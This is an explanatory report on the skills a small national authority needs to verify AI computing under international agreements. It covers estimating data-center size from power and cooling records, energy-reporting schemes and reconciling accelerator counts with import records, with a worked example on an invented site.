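# The technical skills a small national authority needs to verify AI computing

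## What a national authority checks, and the terms it needs

Companies build and run advanced AI models in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. These data centers often serve customers in other countries. If governments agree to limit what anyone may do with such models, each will want evidence that the others are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

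Many proposals start from the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the reasons. The most capable models need huge amounts of computing, and the machines that supply it are easier to find and count than data or algorithms. A state can also withhold machines from someone who breaks the rules, which is hardly possible with an algorithm that anyone can copy. The supply is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

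A national authority is the government office that would do this work inside one country. It collects declarations, checks them, and deals with the international inspectorate, the body that would verify compliance across all parties to an agreement. A declaration is a formal statement of what a company holds or has run. It comes either from an operator, the company that runs a data center, or from a tenant, a customer that uses space or machines there. The authority has four questions to answer, in this order:

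1. What sites exist, and how large are they?
2. How many accelerators (AI chips) do they hold?
3. Who uses the accelerators?
4. What did those users run?

The order matters because each answer limits the next. A site's power supply caps the number of accelerators it can run, and the number of accelerators caps the total computing its users could have done. Without a list of users, the authority doesn't know whose declarations to ask for. Mistakes in early checks also cause mistakes in later ones. For example, an authority that has missed a thousand accelerators will not notice a training run on them.

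Scher and Thiergart propose much the same sequence. They would locate the chips, rule out facilities too small for a large training run, and then check what the remaining ones do. They emphasize tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. A small state is at the end of the chip supply chain, so its officials would track chips mostly by reading import records.

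### The units

An accelerator is a chip designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100, which at its peak performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Sites often mix chips of different speeds, so analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. A server is the computer that houses the accelerators, and it commonly holds eight H100s. The counts for the same shipment can therefore differ by a factor of eight if a customs entry lists servers and a declaration lists accelerators.

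A FLOP is one floating-point operation, for example a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. It measures an amount of computation, not its speed, just as a kilometre measures distance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. One H100 at its peak speed would need roughly 317 years to do that much computation, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

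No job reaches an accelerator's peak speed. Utilization is the share of that speed a job achieves, so an H100 at 40% utilization delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use or reserved for one hour, whatever its utilization.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. It takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. The same AI chips can do both training and inference, so a correct count of chips doesn't show what they were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only large-scale use, which it defines as thousands of AI chips for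 multiple months.

IT power is the electrical power that servers and network equipment use, without cooling and other overhead. If the IT equipment in a hall draws 10 megawatts and the chillers draw another 2, the IT power is 10 megawatts. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of a facility's total energy to its IT energy. A site that consumes 125 gigawatt-hours in a year, including 100 for its IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.25. Peak PUE is the ratio of a facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity.

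### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can include false information or leave something out. Nuclear inspectors check for both problems, under the names correctness and completeness. The distinction also suits computing well, and Baker and colleagues use it to divide the whole verification problem. For declared uses, a verifier must establish that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it must establish that known data centers have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

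Applied to the authority's four questions, the division gives eight checks.

| Question | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| What sites exist? | Does the site have the size and power supply that the operator declared? | Is there a large site that nobody declared? |
| How many accelerators? | Are the declared machines there, and of the declared type? | Did more machines arrive than the operator declared? |
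| Who uses them? | Does each named tenant rent the share it claims? | Does a tenant pass capacity on to someone else? |
| What did they run? | Did the training run have the declared size? | Did the accelerators do other work that nobody declared? |

The right-hand column is harder to check. An official can test a statement by inspecting what it describes, but showing that nothing is missing requires looking everywhere it could be. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the basic difficulties of the field. Compute accounting, which compares all declared uses of the accelerators with the total they could have done, makes the search finite at a known site. A small country has some natural advantage in finding hidden sites. A large data center needs a large grid connection unless it generates its own electricity,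 and the grid company will know its few customers of that size.

How much of this anyone could do today depends on whom they are trying to catch. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations cannot be verified now but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation.

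These judgments are about rival states that use all their resources to hide violations. A national authority usually faces an easier opponent, a company on its own territory that it can legally compel to hand over records and admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors with physical access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. The advantage shrinks if a foreign government backs a tenant, or if the host government wants to ignore violations.

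### The division of work with the inspectorate

That last possibility is one reason to have an inspectorate. Nobody has settled who would do what, but the proposals have much in common. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical US-China agreement under which each side declares in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports, compare them with chip inventories, and request access when the evidence pointed to a breach. The article adds that a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host relevant chips. These could include small countries with no AI developer of their own.

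The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company that supplies the computing would verify the notification before granting access to the machines.

Arms control offers some evidence on how to organize the inspectorate. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Multilateral treaties rely on an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties, because hundreds of mutual inspections are difficult to coordinate. For AI, they propose a new organization that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using power-grid data, chip export data, patterns of cloud use and voluntary measurements.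 It would also inspect sites in response to anomalies and requests from member states, and routinely visit the largest facilities.

Two national bodies, the grid company and the customs office, are the first to hold much of that material. A workable split would therefore have the national authority do the first round of checks. It would collect the records, reconcile them (match two independent records of the same thing and explain each difference), and use its legal powers at home to get missing documents. The inspectorate would compare records between countries to check that chips which leave one state turn up in another, and would lend specialists for the difficult analyses. It would also have to check the authority, since even honest officials may lack the skills for the work.

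The information passed between the two needs limits. The War on the Rocks article points out that even a series of summary reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. If an authority forwarded its complete files, operators would have good reason to resist the next request.

### The legal position in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no binding international agreement appears to oblige a state to make any of these checks. In July, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish an intergovernmental AI body (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), but founding an organization does not by itself give inspectors access to data centers. In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*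 (2026), the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

Three more international agreements followed in November. The San Francisco Declaration concerns the protection of AI supply chains against theft and illicit transfer (The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). A France-led declaration on AI safety commits governments and companies to share information, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has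 explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The rules that do bind data centers come from individual jurisdictions, and the US rule has the longest reach. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

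The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 (1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers), so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

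The rule directly helps a national authority in two ways. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can apply to chips already in place if their use changes later. Suppliers are also expected to keep records of a data center's checks on who owns its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data center refuses to provide these records, the supplier is treated as knowing of a prohibited use. Operators who want American chips therefore have a commercial reason to compile records that the authority can also request.

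The authority's tasks have to come from research proposals, existing AI laws and export-control practice. Export-control practice is the most useful source for counting chips and identifying customers. AI laws such as the EU's provide a threshold for training. Research proposals are almost the only source for testing what a tenant actually ran.

### A state with few specialists

Malaysia has a large data center industry, but its government is still far from having these answers. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the national news agency, reports that the country has approved 117 data center projects, 55 of which have begun operations. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that the law would require data centers to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common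 type of accelerator) they import.

The requirement will cover only GPUs under US export controls. Johari acknowledged in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that his ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information, most had signed confidentiality agreements, and those that only rent out space may know little about who ultimately uses the machines. The government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027. The disclosures Johari listed relate to the size of sites, the number of chips and, eventually, the users, but they do not include what anyone ran on the chips.

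A low-capacity state has only a few officials for the whole task, most of them with other duties, and no specialist regulator for data centers or AI. One or two large, foreign-owned sites hold nearly all the accelerators in the country. The energy ministry has the grid connection files, customs has the import entries, and the company registry has the owners' names, but nobody has ever compared these records. The operators' engineers know far more about the sites than any official does, and the tenants' engineers are abroad.

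### The invented site

The following data center is invented, as are its operator, tenants and all its figures. It is in a state of the kind just described.

| Item (invented) | Figure |
|---|---|
| Servers that the operator declares | 2,500, with eight H100s each |
| Accelerators that the operator declares | 20,000 |
| Servers in the import records | 2,600 |
| Accelerators that Tenant A, a foreign AI developer, rents | 16,000 |
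| Accelerators that a local reseller rents | 3,000 |
| Accelerators that the operator keeps | 1,000 |
| Training runs that Tenant A declares for a 90-day quarter | One |
| Size of that run | 200 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |

The site has about 27 times the computing power at which the US license requirement begins. The three users' shares add up to the declared 20,000 accelerators, but the import records list 100 more servers than the declaration. Those servers would hold 800 accelerators, enough on their own to slightly exceed the US threshold. None of the authority's documents identify the reseller's customers, and its only evidence about the training run is Tenant A's own statement.

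## Estimating a data center's size from power and cooling records

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, and the building has to remove that heat as fast as the servers produce it. Cooling equipment therefore limits the number of accelerators at a site, just as the power supply does. Officials can work out both limits from contracts, permits and equipment lists, often before anyone visits.

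The best-documented method is in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization estimates the size of the world's largest AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. A national authority can use the same formulas with better inputs, because it can demand documents that Epoch AI does not have.

### The records to request

| Record | Who holds it | What it gives | What to watch for |
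|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection agreement | Grid company | The most power the site may draw | Capacity reserved for later phases |
| Interval meter data | Grid company | The power the site actually drew, usually every 15 or 30 minutes | Power generated on site is missing |
| Single-line diagram | Operator | The route of the power from the grid to the servers | Duplicate equipment looks like extra capacity |
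| Generator permits | Environmental regulator | Number and size of generators | Permits describe plans, which may change |
| Cooling equipment schedule | Operator | Type, number and rated capacity of cooling units | Spare units, confusing units of measurement |

The connection agreement limits how much power the data center can draw from the grid. It may state this limit in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which an official converts to megawatts by multiplying by the power factor, a number slightly below 1. A 45 MVA connection with a power factor of 0.95 can deliver about 43 MW. Some agreements also list dates on which the limit will rise, which show when the operator plans to expand.

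Interval meters record energy, so the official has to divide each reading by the length of the interval to get average power. For example, 10,000 kilowatt-hours in 15 minutes is an average of 40,000 kilowatts, or 40 MW. The highest readings of the year come closest to the capacity in use. A lasting increase usually means a new hall has opened. The authority should get this data from the grid company, which bills the site on it and would lose money by understating it.

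A single-line diagram is an engineering drawing that represents each circuit, normally several wires, by one line. For a data center, it would show the route power takes to the chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this route and the losses along it. Medium- and low-voltage distribution loses 2–3%, and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the servers running through an outage, loses another 2–4%. The power supply units in the racks then lose 4–6%, and the voltage regulators beside the chips lose 8–12%.

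The official needs the electrical diagram to see whether the site has a second grid connection or its own generators, which the main meter would miss. The diagram also shows which equipment is duplicated. If a site has two 30 MW transformers and either can carry the whole load, it is a 30 MW site. Finally, the diagram shows where the operator measures IT power. Dividing the site's total power by PUE already removes the losses upstream of that point, so an official who then subtracts UPS losses has normally counted them twice.

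Generator permits exist because diesel engines and gas turbines pollute the air. Besides the generators, an application often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Epoch AI finds that the backup generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. A low total is therefore weak evidence that a site is small.

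The cooling schedule lists each unit's type and rated capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the two common designs: chillers that pass the heat to water that evaporates in a cooling tower, and air-cooled chillers that blow outside air over refrigerator coils. The official adds up the capacities of the units that are meant to run together and leaves out the spares. Capacities may be given in tons. A ton of refrigeration is about 3.5 kW of heat and a cooling tower ton is about 4.4 kW, so confusing them causes a 25% error.

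### Turning cooling capacity into IT power

Epoch AI uses two formulas for cooling:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must remove along with heat from the servers. Total cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

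An official with the schedule can read the capacity per unit directly. Epoch AI usually infers it from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space, using relationships it found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and its model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's rule is three gallons per minute for each cooling tower ton, so that flow corresponds to 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW.

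Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscaler sites (those of giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence of a different value. The Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, while Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE is usually a little higher than the annual average because cooling takes more power on hot days, so officials should ask for the site's own figure for the hottest weeks. A 41 MW facility has about 29 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4 and 34 MW at 1.2, a difference of thousands of accelerators.

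### Turning IT power into accelerators

A third formula connects power to chips:

IT power = number of accelerators × server power per accelerator × 1.14

Server power per accelerator is each accelerator's share of the server's total power, including the power used by ordinary processors and memory. The factor of 1.14 accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI took it from expert advice and the reference design for one of Nvidia's systems, and applies it to all types of chip. To estimate the number of accelerators, the official divides IT power by server power per accelerator and then by 1.14. Epoch AI considers this model more trustworthy than the one for cooling, although the chip data it requires is harder to get.

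The formula works only if the official knows the type of accelerator. When Epoch AI doesn't know, it looks at which chips the owner was buying about one quarter before the hall opened. An authority can ask for invoices. Even then, product names make it easy to miscount accelerators, because an Nvidia GB200 "superchip" contains two accelerators, and a GB200 NVL72 system contains 72 accelerators but only 36 superchips. Data sheets also tend to list the speed for a special kind of calculation (with "sparsity"), which is double the speed for most uses.

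Chip type matters even more for estimating computing capacity than for estimating the number of chips, because newer chips provide more capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 1,019,000 H100s, or about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A site full of H100s has about 690 per megawatt. An operator who replaced its H100s with hardware like Abilene's could raise its computing capacity by about 80% without drawing more power, and none of the five records would necessarily show the change.

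### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exact. In other cases it compared the cooling model with a separate reference, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. This range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI used the reference data to tune the model, and the largest error was greater before tuning.

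Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, which is a more useful figure for planning. Based on product specifications, actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large from this cause.

Analysts usually compare several estimates rather than rely on one. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on power capacity, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. This method works only if the sources are independent. A permit application, a press release and a declaration may all repeat one figure from the operator's original plan,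 in which case their agreement adds no evidence. Grid meter readings and a cooling schedule are a better combination, because an operator would have to falsify two unrelated records to make them agree on a wrong number.

Epoch AI's worst published error came from misidentifying equipment. It applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which an official with the cooling schedule would have seen on the first page. If the official has only a photograph, the best protection is to have an engineer identify the equipment before anyone makes the estimate.

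### Working the invented site

The invented operator declares 20,000 H100s in servers of eight. The manufacturer's rating for such a server is 10.2 kW, according to Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, so each accelerator accounts for 1.275 kW. The calculation is then short:

1. 20,000 accelerators × 1.275 kW = 25.5 MW of server power.
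2. 25.5 MW × 1.14 = about 29 MW of IT power.
3. 29 MW × 1.4 = about 41 MW of facility power.

This example uses a peak PUE of 1.4 because the hypothetical operator is not a hyperscaler. If the declaration is true, the grid connection should be at least 41 MW, unless the site generates some of its own power. The cooling equipment should be able to remove between 29 and 41 MW of heat. The backup generators should total roughly 41 MW if the operator wants to keep everything running during an outage.

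Even if the records match these figures, an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 either way leaves a range of about 14,300 to 28,000 accelerators. A site with twice the declared number would need about 81 MW, and the authority would probably notice. The 100 extra servers in the import records would hold 800 accelerators, which need only about 1.2 MW of IT power, or 1.6 MW with cooling and other overhead. That is 4% of the total, far too little for this check to detect.

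The authority's records are better than Epoch AI's, so it could narrow the range, but probably not to 4%. One obstacle is that servers may draw less power than their rating. Vercellino and colleagues cite an experiment in which H100 servers training AI models peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below the rating. If every server at the invented site behaved like that, the declared 20,000 accelerators would draw about 34 MW at most, and an official who assumed the full rating would conclude that the site had only 16,500. The site could also run about 24,300 accelerators without exceeding the expected 41 MW.

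A high meter reading is more informative than a low one. If the meter recorded 60 MW, the declared machines could not have used that much power even at their full rating, and the operator would have to explain what used the rest. A reading of 25 MW would be consistent with the declaration, because some machines may have been idle.

### What can mislead an official

Contracted and actual load are easy to confuse. Epoch AI says that the data centers it tracks typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. For the invented site, that is about 24 to 33 MW, and someone who mistook this average for the capacity would estimate only 12,000 to 16,000 accelerators. If the operator had reserved 80 MW to allow for future growth, someone relying on the contract alone would overestimate the number at about 39,000.

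One reason for such gaps is that large sites open in stages, and companies do not always make the stages clear, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes. Work can also be delayed, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Every figure in the authority's file therefore needs a date and a note of whether it describes a plan or installed equipment.

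A grid meter understates a data center's power use when the site generates some of its own electricity. Stargate Abilene was designed to start on its own gas-fired power and connect to the grid later. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Backup systems can have the same effect for shorter periods. After a fault on a transmission line in Virginia in July 2024, several data centers switched to their own backup supplies, and demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW. A grid meter would make such a site appear to have shut down, even though its servers may have kept working. An official can ask for generator logs and the site's gas and diesel bills to estimate how much power it generated itself.

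Cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power. Mughees and colleagues list 26 disturbances on the Texas grid between 2023 and September 2025 in which crypto facilities shed more than 100 MW each time, over twice the load of the invented site. Mining machines generally use chips that do only one kind of calculation and can't train AI models. The connection agreement would look much the same for either use, so someone has to check the equipment invoices or go inside. A site confirmed to be a mine should stay on the authority's list, because its grid connection could later supply AI servers.

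An official can more easily tell an ordinary data center from an AI one by knowing how many racks it contains. Epoch AI says 10 kW per rack is common in data centers not used for AI, compared with more than 100 kW for an Nvidia rack with 72 accelerators. A rack of four H100 servers falls in between, with a combined rating of about 41 kW. At the many sites that house both kinds of equipment, the official has to subtract the power of the ordinary servers before estimating the number of accelerators. Rapid variations in power can also distinguish AI work from other computing, but billing meters are too slow to record them.

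### Finding sites that nobody declared

A small country can start with the grid company's list of large customers, then look at each address in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top, either around the building or on its roof. Backup generators appear as smaller rectangles in a row beside the building. The third feature is a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

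Power and cooling equipment can be hard to see from outside. Substations in China are often inside buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists says the same may be true in hot, dry countries such as the UAE. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of accelerators. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as racks consume more power.

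Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten meters per pixel, which is enough to spot land clearing and new buildings. Counting cooling fans takes paid images at about 30 centimeters per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Most governments could afford to buy a few images a year of specific addresses, but not to photograph a whole country repeatedly at that resolution.

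Searches work best with a hint about where to look. Epoch AI learned from a news report that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. It found freshly cleared land there on satellite images and identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, it also found unreported Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about searches without any hint, because the buildings can be too generic to recognize and smaller data centers may occupy existing offices or factories. Its guide covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the invented site, at about 41 MW, is just below that range.

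A hidden site would be easiest to detect during construction, which changes a large area of land over many months. A finished data center looks almost the same from one satellite image to the next. Thermal images might help find sites already in operation, since the servers' heat has to leave the building. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, but the Federation of American Scientists still treats using them for this purpose as a subject for research.

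An authority can also start from a public database. Epoch AI estimates that, as of November 6, 2026, its database covers 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. When it opened a year earlier with 13 American sites, it covered about 15%. It now has 96 sites, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Most are in the United States, but the fifth largest by IT power is in Malaysia. The Malaysian government can therefore compare that operator's future disclosures with an independent estimate of 473 MW.

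However, Epoch AI's database is probably missing more than half of the world's capacity. Epoch AI prioritizes large and recent sites, and acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. An authority should treat a listing as a reason to ask questions about a site, and should not conclude anything from a site's absence.

### What happens when governments ask for energy data

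Some governments already require data centers to report their energy use. The largest such scheme is the European Union's, which covers sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. By May 15 each year, operators must report figures including installed IT power, floor area, and total and IT energy use, generally for the previous calendar year. An official would want most of these figures for the calculations above.

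The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants prepared, found that only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers (35%) reported in the first round. Six member states supplied no usable figures. The compliance rate is uncertain because nobody knew how many sites were above the reporting threshold, and 21% of those that reported were below it. No member state could supply full information on the number of data centers in its territory, which a verification authority would need first.

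Size and wealth did not guarantee a high reporting rate. Germany received returns from an estimated 73% of its data centers, Ireland from 15% and Sweden from 7%. The European Commission report says Ireland struggled to set up the systems needed to collect the data. The responsible department replied, in the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, that no member state had supplied full information and that the department was working with the industry on improvements.

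Many of the returns that did arrive contained errors. The consultants judged 76.8% of the reporting data centers reliable after testing whether their figures were plausible. Three of the tests would suit a small authority, because they need only a spreadsheet:

- Total energy must be at least as large as IT energy. A PUE below 1.05 or above 2.5 needs a second look.
- Energy divided by installed power gives the number of hours a site would have run at full load. A year has only 8,760 hours, but some returns implied more, and others fewer than 50.
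- Power divided by floor area should be realistic. Some returns implied less than 5 watts per square meter.

A failed test may have an innocent explanation. Some operators had probably confused their units, and a site that opened late in the year can have a very high PUE because its cooling was running before most of the servers arrived. The operating-hours test can also reveal undeclared machines. The invented site has about 29 MW of IT power, so its IT equipment cannot use more than about 255 gigawatt-hours in a year. If the operator reported 300, either the figure would be wrong or the site would hold more equipment than declared.

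Missing data is a bigger problem than inaccurate data. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), 104 data centers in the Netherlands reported in 2025, while estimates of the total ranged from 184 to 289. Of those that reported, 27% gave no figure for energy use, and these made up 48% of the floor space. A government that relied on these returns would know where many large sites were but not how much power they used.

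Many operators, including some in Malaysia, only rent out space and may be unable to disclose how much power their tenants' servers use. The authority can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the grid company for each site's total power use and the operator for the power it supplies to each tenant's racks. If the country has only one or two large sites, officials can also phone operators about missing reports, which would hardly be feasible with two thousand sites.

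The EU plans to turn the returns into public labels. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* reports that the Commission proposed the scheme in September 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. The labels would grade PUE from A (1.15 or less) to G (more than 1.9). They would give a site's actual average PUE, which outsiders could use to check Epoch AI's default values. But they would not reveal the site's size. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) explains that the scheme does not provide for publishing each site's total electricity consumption and keeps other site-level data confidential. Sites that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt from reporting the data.

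To use such returns, a verification authority would therefore need legal permission to see the confidential part and to pass at least a summary to the international inspectorate. This permission is easier to write into a new reporting law than to add after operators have submitted data on a promise of secrecy.

### The skills this takes

Most of the work requires knowledge of buildings and electricity, and very little knowledge of AI. The person in charge should be able to follow a single-line diagram from the grid to the racks and identify spare equipment. They also need to know the difference between a megawatt, a megawatt-hour and a megavolt-ampere. Electrical engineers who plan grid connections and many energy auditors use these skills routinely.

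Cooling requires a separate specialist, a building-services engineer who can tell an air-cooled condenser from a cooling tower and judge how much of the rated capacity is available on a hot day. The authority needs this person only when a new site files its documents or an existing one expands, so a part-time arrangement with a public works department or a university would be enough.

An analyst also has to find peaks, lasting step changes and missing periods in the meter data. A year of 15-minute readings is about 35,000 rows, which fits in a spreadsheet. Judging uncertainty is harder. The authority can use an estimate such as "14,000 to 28,000 accelerators, if they are all H100s", but a single figure of 20,000 claims more than a power record can support.

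Interpreting satellite images is the one task that a small authority should probably leave to others. The Federation of American Scientists' guide, written by a trained analyst with years of professional experience, warns that it may be a barrier for newcomers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own imagery analysts for nuclear safeguards. If an AI inspectorate had them too, a national official would only need to send it the data center's address and the date construction supposedly began.

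## Reconciling accelerator counts with import records

Import records can be accurate to a single server, whereas a power estimate for the invented site could be wrong by thousands of accelerators. Very few countries make AI accelerators, so nearly every one in a small state was imported and has a customs form, unless somebody smuggled it in. The authority has to turn these forms into a count it can compare with the accelerators in the building.

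### Building the ledger

The calculation is the one that any warehouse uses:

Expected stock = opening stock + imports − re-exports − scrapped units

Opening stock is the number of machines present on the day the ledger begins. It is zero at a new site, while at an older one the official either works back through the records to the first delivery or starts from a physical count. Re-exports are machines that entered the country and later left it. For scrapped units, the official should ask for a recycler's certificate that lists serial numbers, because an operator could easily claim to have scrapped a machine that went somewhere else. A ledger for one site also needs to include transfers to and from other sites in the country.

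Each server should have its own row, with its serial number, model, number of accelerators, owner, customs entry, arrival date and current location. Totals can match by accident. If 50 servers leave without a record and 50 others arrive without one, the total is still correct, but comparing serial numbers would reveal 100 discrepancies.

Suppose that the invented site's building was empty when the ledger began and that no agency has a record of any machine leaving.

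| Line (invented site) | Servers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 |
| Imports | 2,600 | 20,800 |
| Re-exports | 0 | 0 |
| Scrapped units | 0 | 0 |
| Expected stock | 2,600 | 20,800 |
| Operator's declaration | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Difference | 100 | 800 |

None of this requires knowledge of AI. Stock auditors and customs officers who supervise bonded warehouses already keep similar accounts and would mainly have to learn the product names.

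### Why customs codes are not enough

Customs offices classify goods under the Harmonized System, a list of product codes that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country, and governments add their own digits after those. No six-digit code separates AI hardware from other computing equipment.

Importers normally declare a complete server under heading 8471, which also covers laptops and desktop computers. Within that heading, they usually use code 8471.50, for processing units. They may declare an accelerator card, or a board with eight accelerators, under 8473.30 with memory modules and other computer parts, or under 8471.80 as an additional unit for a computer. Bare chips belong under 8542.31, as do processors for phones and cars.

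An official therefore has to search all of these codes and then narrow the results, most easily by price. A server with eight H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while most ordinary servers cost thousands or tens of thousands. Keeping only entries above $100,000 per unit would remove most of the irrelevant ones, but also any loose accelerators and any AI server whose importer had understated the price. Some importers bring in server cases and accelerators separately, so an official who treats both entries as complete servers will count the same machines twice.

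Customs officers may not have examined the entries closely. Many countries charge no duty on computers and chips under a World Trade Organization agreement, so a wrong code or a vague description doesn't reduce government revenue.

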